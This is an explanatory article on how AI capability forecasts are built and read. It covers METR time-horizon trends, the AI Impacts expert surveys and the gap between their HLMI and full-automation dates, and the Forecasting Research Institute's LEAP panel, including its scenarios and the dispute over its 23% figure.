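# Forecasting How Capable AI Will Become and How Fast

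## What an assumption about AI progress has to specify

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and how soon. An economist predicting how many office jobs will exist in 2035 and a safety researcher estimating the chance of a catastrophe both have to assume something about future AI capabilities. Forecasters survey AI researchers, run standing panels and markets where people bet on outcomes, extend past trends, build models from the money and computing power that go into AI, look for upper limits, or write scenarios. People whose work depends on AI progress often adopt one of these forecasts without saying so, or implicitly assume that AI will stay as it is.

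AI capabilities are uneven at the starting point, late 2026. Systems are strongest at work whose result someone can check quickly, above all programming. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that the skills useful for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Leading models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). At the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong tried six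 models on the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

### Capability, adoption and effect

Capability is what an AI system can do at a stated reliability and cost, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is the spread of that capability into use. Effects on society, such as changes in jobs and wages, are a further step.

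Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory has an AI system that matches invoices to orders and pays suppliers as well as an accounts clerk does. The clerk's employer may start using it only in 2034, after a software company has built a product around it, the auditors have accepted its records and the contract for the old accounting package has expired. The job may last until 2045, when the clerk retires and the firm hires no replacement, or it may never disappear, because the clerk now chases late payers, which the firm never had time to do. Three forecasters who name 2028, 2034 and 2045 need not disagree, because they may be dating different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND make a similar distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, noting that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who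 predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

The length of these gaps is disputed. Studies cited by Sarma and colleagues found that after American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. Sarma and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that AI is comparable. Companies deliver AI over the internet, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, and very capable systems might help with their own installation. However, "adoption" can mean a person opening a chatbot or a hospital reorganising its wards around one, which is a much larger change.

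In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades, because methods, the products that companies build on them, and adoption each move at their own speed. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example from programming, where the language model is the method, the AI code editor is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it. This view is compatible with fast AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capability to keep improving quickly and still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, though they want to know whether regulators could make the trials faster.

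The limited evidence suggests that capability is a poor guide to adoption. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found less use in healthcare and more in science than an earlier study had predicted. Adoption, in turn, is a poor guide to jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them. According to Prospect magazine, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, has since brought in more than 250 AI models, mostly for radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. But a hospital that needs 250 models probably has no single model that does everything a radiologist does, so Hinton may have been wrong about capability as well as jobs.

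### Ceiling, rate and level

Even an assumption about capability alone can be a ceiling, a rate, or a level by a date. A ceiling is an upper limit on what AI systems can do, whether permanently, during some period, or with some method. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, holds that today's kind of language model cannot reach human-level intelligence, but he expects a different method to get there, so his ceiling applies to only one method. A rate is how fast some stated measure of capability rises. A level by a date is the most familiar form, as in "AI will do a clerk's work by 2030."

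A small calculation shows how these fit together. One common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Suppose the horizon is 8 hours today and doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it is 8 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours, unless it has reached a ceiling. Forecaster A assumes the horizon doubles every 8 months with no ceiling. Forecaster B assumes it doubles every 4 months up to a ceiling of 64 hours.

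| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 23 hours | 64 hours | 181 hours |
| Forecaster B | 64 hours | 64 hours | 64 hours |

A and B both expect 64 hours at the two-year mark, but B expects to reach that level a year earlier, and by the third year A's figure is almost three times B's. An economist who uses only the two-year figure can't tell whether the disruption comes early and stops or comes late and keeps growing.

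Cunningham (2025) complains in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that most academic forecasts of AI's economic effect in practice assume a rate of progress of zero. The rate can also change over time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at that company. Cotra (2026) summarises the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that capability at Anthropic rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The uncertainty is wide, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Someone who accepts the figure still has to decide whether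 the faster pace will hold, rise again or fall back.

### The parts of a checkable statement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Nothing that happens in 2026 or later could prove that sentence wrong, no matter how carefully one defines powerful AI. A forecast has to be more specific than this for events to count against it.

An assumption about AI progress has to specify a measure and the tasks it covers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) with the lengths OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. At the same 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A forecast about "week-long tasks" could therefore be badly wrong about office work even if it is right about benchmarks. Wording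 matters in surveys too. In one survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two descriptions of human-level AI were 69 years apart.

An assumption about AI progress also has to specify how reliably a system can do a task. METR's earlier set of software tasks included 19 that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time but only four reliably. An employer cares about the four, while a hacker who can keep trying may care about the 14. The assumption also has to specify cost, because employers won't replace a clerk with a system that does the same work for ten times the clerk's wage.

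An assumption about AI progress also has to specify the conditions it depends on. Sarma and colleagues say that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement, and they list what could interrupt this: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation. A forecaster who does not account for a deliberate slowdown should say so.

Last, a forecaster can name in advance the evidence that would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects slow progress should reconsider if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, and thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research, but full automation is a much higher threshold than the one Sarma and colleagues propose.

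"AI will soon transform work" has none of these parts. One piece of it, rewritten with illustrative numbers, might read:

> At least one AI system on general sale will process a test set of 1,000 real invoices from 50 firms, from receipt to payment, without human help. Experienced bookkeepers who do not know who did the work will find at least 98% of the payments correct, and the system will cost less than a quarter of a clerk's wage for the same job. The chance of this is 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028, 70% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2035, if no government or group of leading companies deliberately slows AI development. If the best system still gets fewer than 85% of the payments right at the end of 2027, the chance by the end of 2029 falls to 40%.

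The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. Prediction platforms have to narrow "human-level AI" in the same way so that they can settle the question, and Sarma and colleagues think the easier target probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys. The rewritten claim doesn't cover whether firms will buy the system or whether clerks will lose their jobs. Those questions need their own measures, perhaps the share of firms that use the system to pay most of their invoices and the number of clerks in official employment statistics.

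### Medians, percentiles and conditions

The dates in the invoice forecast form a rough probability distribution. The median is the end of 2028, which means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. The 10th percentile is the end of 2027 and the 90th is the end of 2035, so the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the event happens between those dates. The distribution extends much further after the median than before it, because a technology can be many years late but cannot arrive before today. Another forecaster might have the same median but put the 90th percentile at 2070, and quoting only "2028" would hide that difference.

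A forecast can give percentiles for a capability level as well as for a date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the best model's time horizon at the end of the year, measured on METR's software tasks at a 50% success rate. The record was then about five hours. Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40, leaving a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 5 March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The "working week" that Faisal reported in November is close to the original 80th percentile, but the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then. Readers can make the comparison only because Cotra specified the measure, the success rate and the spread.

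The 70% for 2029 in the invoice example is a conditional forecast, since it applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. An unconditional forecast takes account of everything the forecaster believes may happen. Say the forecaster sees a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and in that case only a 20% chance that the system exists by the end of 2029. The unconditional figure is

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 20% = 57.5%.

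Which figure is useful depends on the reader. A pension fund cannot affect the outcome, so it needs the 57.5%. A minister deciding whether to slow AI development needs both the 70% and the 20%, because the difference between them is roughly how much the forecaster thinks the decision would change the probability. Sarma and colleagues believe decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because an unconditional probability doesn't show how their own choices would affect the outcome, so they recommend conditional questions.

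### From evidence to jobs and risk

Cunningham arranges the data on AI's economic impact as a waterfall. Benchmark scores, which measure capability, are at the top, followed by studies of how much more productive AI makes people, figures on who has adopted it, records of what they use it for, and, at the bottom, changes in hiring and wages. Forecasts can follow a similar order. Test results, expert opinion and spending on computing power go into a capability forecast. An economist then estimates a number of jobs from that forecast and from assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and what their workers do next.

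Suppose there is a 70% chance that the invoice system exists by the end of 2029. If it does, there is a 60% chance that most firms use it by 2035, and if they do, a 50% chance that a third of clerks' jobs have gone by 2040. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. Halving the first probability to 35% halves the result to 10.5%, so a forecast that takes its first number from a headline can be far off even if the research on adoption and employment is careful.

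Forecasters often do not connect the steps. When Cunningham wrote in October 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected rapid progress in capability but fairly flat economic figures. They may have expected slow adoption. Cunningham mentions another possibility, that uncertainty about capability and disagreement among forecasters smoothed out the dramatic changes some of them expected.

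Estimates of catastrophic risk start from the same capability forecast, but they may not need to assume wide adoption. If an AI system could help design a dangerous virus, one group with access to the system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety measures to follow developments in capability. They think labour and education policy can follow changes in the economy, which leave more time to react. Slow adoption by firms would give clerks more time to find other work but would do little to delay the misuse of a system that already exists.

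## Surveys of AI researchers

The most direct way to get a forecast of AI progress is to ask the people who build AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the largest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon". The newest published results are from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, combined their answers into a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. The journal version came out in October 2025, two years after the researchers gave their answers.

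### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Respondents could claim $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts assigned most questions at random to keep the survey short, so nobody saw every question. Some respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility,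 not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service that is meant to be done by humans. It received 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

A second random draw decided the form of the question. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL). Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. About 200 people gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once, so Grace and colleagues excluded those answers.

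Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a type of curve suited to waiting times, to each person's three pairs. They chose the curve's two adjustable numbers, its shape and scale, to minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the person's stated probabilities. For every future year, they then took the mean of the probabilities on all the individual curves.

Suppose only two people had replied. Ines expects a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 35. Paul, who got the other form of the question, gives 3% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 40. For a gamma curve of shape 2 and scale *θ*, the chance that the event has happened within *t* years is

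1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) × e^(−*t*/*θ*).

The curve passes within one percentage point of each of Ines's answers when *θ* is 9 years, and within two points of Paul's when *θ* is 40 years.

| Years after the survey | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 31% | 65% | 85% | 94% | 100% |
| Paul | 3% | 9% | 17% | 26% | 59% |
| Average | 17% | 37% | 51% | 60% | 80% |

The average of Ines's and Paul's forecasts reaches 50% after about 29 years, which would be 2052 for a survey taken in 2023. Ines's own forecast reaches 50% after 15 years and Paul's after 67. The average takes about 120 years to reach 90%, and almost all of that long tail comes from Paul's forecast, since Ines is nearly certain after 40 years.

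Averaging the two halfway points instead would have given 41 years. Averaging years doesn't work with real answers, because some people write "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) used the raw data and found that respondents' mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

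Adamczewski also checked whether the gamma curves distort the result. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through every point, the combined forecast hardly changed. It changed more when he used the median probability for each year instead of the mean, though he has little confidence that the median is better.

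### The published forecasts

| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved earlier by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The FAOL date moved later by 26 years between 2016 and 2022, and then earlier by 48 years by October 2023. Shorter-term expectations changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average, the 50% dates for these tasks moved earlier by one year, though 11 of them moved later.

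A change in who answered probably doesn't explain the jump. The 2022 survey had invited authors from only two conferences, but in 2023, people who had published at either of those two gave an HLMI date within about three months of everyone else's.

The narrow band around the curve in the published chart of the HLMI forecast shows how precisely the survey measured the average, though it is easy to misread as the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and examined that range. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, answers clustered near 0% and near 100%. A 50% chance of FAOL by 2116 is therefore an average of answers, and most respondents don't hold that view themselves, much like the 2052 that comes from combining Ines's and Paul's forecasts.

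### Why HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the gap was more than 60 years in every round. Yet FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI or slightly earlier. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left, and FAOL only requires that people could build those machines. The gap also appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting didn't cause it. Among people who named a year, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

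Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap. One difference they point to is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could explain some of the gap, but it would explain all of it only if respondents thought a major disruption was very likely. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50. Even if a disruption were certain to prevent FAOL, respondents would need to think one at least 80% likely to get from 50% to 10%.

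The two groups also answered different questions beforehand. The FAOL group first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date for all jobs. The HLMI group didn't get these questions, and "every task" may have made them think of the short, well-defined tasks that AI researchers use as tests. Of the two explanations, this one seems more likely to me for most respondents, but nobody has tested it by asking the same preliminary questions before the HLMI question.

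Readers usually see only the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. A reader who takes "2047" from one of the six probably doesn't know that the survey also produced a later date for nearly the same question.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of the question also affects the forecasts. For HLMI, the averaged curve reached 50% after 17 years among people who named years and after 34 years among people who gave probabilities for fixed years. The headline date of 2047 blends these two results, roughly 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022 but don't explain it. People may take the years on the form as a hint about what range is reasonable.

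The two effects add up in estimates of the chance that machines will be able to do all human work within 20 years of the survey. The median answer puts this chance at 50% among people who named years for HLMI, 30% among people who gave probabilities for HLMI, and 2% among people who gave probabilities for FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so these groups should hold similar views, and the difference between 2% and 50% comes from the wording.

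Adamczewski pools all the forecasts, giving equal weight to those for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Using the median, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates and leaving out the 50% date. Pooling stops people from picking the date they prefer, but it can't show which question better captures what researchers believe. Adamczewski allows that expert opinion on such a question may be unstable.

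### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Before 2016 the usual reference was a much smaller survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies. They also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. The median answers, reported without fitting curves, were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

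| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while the largest group came from meetings devoted to human-level AI. The objection is fair. The overall median in the table is ten years earlier than the median for the most-cited authors, which suggests roughly how much the choice of respondents mattered. AI Impacts avoided this problem by inviting everyone who had published at the chosen venues.

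Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of human-level AI tend to be about 25 years away, no matter when people are asked. Their survey's median was about 27 years away, and the 2023 figure for HLMI was 24. But the AI Impacts forecast was 45 years away in 2016 and 38 in 2022, so researchers weren't repeating a fixed number. It is harder to say whether they became more optimistic after 2013, because the definition, the sample and the method of averaging all changed.

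### Who answers and what they know

With a 15% response rate, the views of people who don't respond matter a great deal. Suppose respondents on average give a 50% chance by 2047 and the other 85% would have given 30%. The average for everyone invited would then be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30%, or 33%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey because he thought that even writing such a questionnaire showed bias. If many sceptics refuse for the same reason, the dates surveys forecast will be too early.

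AI Impacts took several steps against this. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people left when they saw the questions. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who had not replied, and found that women, highly cited authors and people in industry were less likely to take part. HLMI dates did not differ significantly by citation count or years in the field, but respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, which would make the combined date slightly too late.

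These checks make a large bias less likely, but they compare people's careers, not their opinions. Two researchers with the same job and the same number of citations may still differ in whether they think the question is worth answering. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could say why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

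Another objection is that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing when it will reach a given level. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are not expert forecasters, and only 7.6% of them said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Researchers do know which problems in their own area are hard, but that may help them more in forecasting the next few years than in forecasting 2047. Forecasting specialists haven't obviously done better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had recently underestimated the pace of progress, but by less than superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments.

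The most damaging objection is that respondents' answers are inconsistent, and the survey checks confirm this. Respondents were randomly assigned to questions, so the inconsistency can't be explained by different kinds of people getting different questions. A larger sample wouldn't fix the problem, since it would only make the estimate of each inconsistent answer more precise.

### Using an estimate that moved 13 years

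The jump from 2060 to 2047 is less surprising given how slowly the forecast probability rises over time. In Adamczewski's reading of the 2023 HLMI forecast, the chance is 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. With such a slow rise, a fairly small change in the probabilities people give can move the 50% date by a decade. The 50% date is therefore a poor summary, and anyone who needs a single number would do better to ask for the probability by a year that matters to them.

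Comparisons between rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical and any effect it had should be similar each time. In 2023, the half of respondents who gave probabilities predicted later dates than the other half, but even they put a 50% chance of HLMI sooner than the whole 2022 sample had, so researchers did come to expect it sooner. This shift is a poor guide to the next one, since the date had barely moved in the previous six years. It also doesn't show what researchers think in December 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same experts repeatedly, is better suited to tracking such changes.

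The survey can also be used to check assumptions that people make without argument. A model that gives machines no chance of doing all human work in the next 50 years conflicts with the survey, since the median answer was 10% even for the version of the question that drew the most sceptical answers. A plan that treats HLMI as certain within ten years has as little support, since the median probability for that was also 10% among researchers who gave probabilities in 2023.

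For anything in between, a user can try the whole range. A pension fund could run its projections with a 2% chance of full automation within 20 years and again with 50%. If it would choose the same investments both times, it doesn't need to know which wording gave the right estimate. Otherwise, it will need a different kind of evidence, such as measurements of what AI systems can already do.

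## Repeated expert panels and prediction markets

AI Impacts recruits its respondents afresh for each survey, so its forecasts can change just because different people replied. Suppose half of 100 respondents give some event a 20% chance and the other half give it 60%, for an average of 40%. If half of the sceptics ignore the next survey, the average rises to 47%, although nobody has changed their mind. In a panel, researchers ask the same people again, so they can compare each person's new answer with the old one.

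The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute sends the panel a survey, or "wave", about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years.

### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute looked for experts a government might consult, and recruited 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies and 68 economists.

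Each wave has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on them. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year. The institute fixes the resolution criteria in advance, which allows it to pay prizes for accuracy. It also asks experts for written reasons, and received 1.7 million words of them in the first three waves. Experts often read the same evidence differently. One thought the years since ChatGPT's launch gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress in the next five, while another thought progress over roughly the same period had been immense.

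Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists joined, and others came in through recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the experts first invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those first invited but only 8% of those who answered. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, the main results hardly changed. Like AI Impacts' checks, this reweighting can't correct for opinions that nobody recorded.

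In the first three waves, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity, up from about 1%. Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and company staff gave similar answers, and superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts. The public expected less than the experts in 71% of comparisons.

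Individual experts still disagreed widely. On work hours, a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 9% or less and another quarter gave 30% or more. Murphy and colleagues also calculated how much of the total variance came from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, if one expert expects 10% and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance between them is 100 and the variance within each forecast is 25, so disagreement makes up 80% of the total. Across LEAP's questions it made up 51%, so someone who knew which expert to trust would still face about half of the variance.

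### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

In its first wave, the institute described three states that AI might have reached by the end of 2030. They describe what AI can do, regardless of what firms and regulators do with it. An AI system counts as having a capability if it is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than one would in 2025 for the same working time.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
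|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Runs laboratories with human assistants and makes fast, incremental advances | Does years of research in days, weeks or months and produces breakthroughs such as tailored cancer cures |
| Software | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take an expert 8 hours | Handles almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
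| Office work | Resolves most customer complaints; does well-defined assistant tasks of up to an hour | Can replace nearly all of a customer service team; runs projects lasting several days | Matches or beats every customer service agent, paralegal and bookkeeper; manages companies like a highly competent chief executive |
| Writing | Writes decent short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Writes novels that publishers could release after normal editing | Writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
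| Music | Makes a song as good as a typical major-label release | Makes a song as good as the labels' best | Makes an album as good as a Grammy winner |
| Driving | Cannot yet drive everywhere a person can | Drives anywhere on the road that a person can | Also drives off-road, and is 99.9% safer than people |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home, as fast and reliably as most people | Do kitchen chores and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, better than most people |
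| Factory robots | Do precise, repetitive jobs | Switch between jobs without much reprogramming | Do the full range of jobs, including those needing the most dexterity and judgment |

AI may advance at different speeds in different rows. A panellist in December 2030 might see AI that no freelance programmer can beat and robots that still need help with the dishwasher, and would then have to choose the column that fits best overall. An economist who uses the "rapid progress" scenario to estimate effects on office jobs is also assuming robots that can replace plumbers.

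Bouchard (2025) argues in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumes too much progress. None of the three scenarios describes a world in which AI barely improves, and panellists may treat the slowest as a sensible minimum. One of the report's authors replied that panellists could also choose "slow" for anything slower, and that some thought AI had already reached that scenario. The two sides may have been thinking of different rows. The software row looks modest now that leading models complete some week-long tasks, but the robotics row is still demanding. Giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, with almost no progress, would show how much the choice of scenarios affects the answers.

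### The dispute over the 23% figure

When the institute first released the report in November 2025, it said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But it had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard compares this to an election forecast. A candidate who is predicted to get 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, but certainly not a 55% chance.

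Let *p* be the chance that progress is rapid, *a* the share of the panel that would say "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share that would say so if it isn't. The expected share is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Three panellists with very different views can arrive at the same number:

| | Chance of rapid progress (*p*) | Share saying "rapid" if it is (*a*) | Share saying "rapid" if it isn't (*b*) | Expected share |
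|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 0% | any | 24% | 24% |
| Ben | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Carla | 40% | 54% | 4% | 24% |

Amira is sure that progress won't be rapid but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. Carla thinks rapid progress is quite likely but expects the panel to split over whether it happened. The expected share of the panel that calls progress rapid is guaranteed to equal the probability of rapid progress only if everyone on the panel will call progress rapid when it is and nobody will when it isn't.

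The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Ben thinks the most likely outcome is that 10% of the panel will say "rapid". He should answer 24%, the average of the outcomes he expects, if the penalty is the square of his error, but 10% if the penalty is the size of the error. Few panellists are likely to have worked this out after reading pages of scenarios, and some may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead.

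The report's author defended the question because the institute can score forecasts against a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the institute could also have asked for each person's own probability of rapid progress. By early December 2025 it had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't affect most of LEAP's other results, but the 23% can't be used as the probability of rapid progress in an economic model or a risk estimate.

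### When the panel expects AGI

For Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for that question as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, as AI that beats the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, with no limit on cost.

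The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's heading shortens this to a median forecast of 2050, which leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% puts it back:

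| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the institute published separate medians, and the product of two medians need not equal the median of the product. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

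LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than the HLMI of the AI Impacts surveys, since it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. Yet LEAP's date is about ten years later than AI Impacts' 2047 date for HLMI. The wording of LEAP's question may explain part of the gap, because panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and some may not agree until years after a system has met the definition. AI Impacts also averages whole probability curves, while LEAP reports the median answer, so the two dates would differ somewhat even if everyone held the same views.

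### How panellists changed their minds

The AGI question was new in Wave 8, so the panel's answers can't yet show whether its expected AGI dates have changed. The institute did repeat a question from the first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

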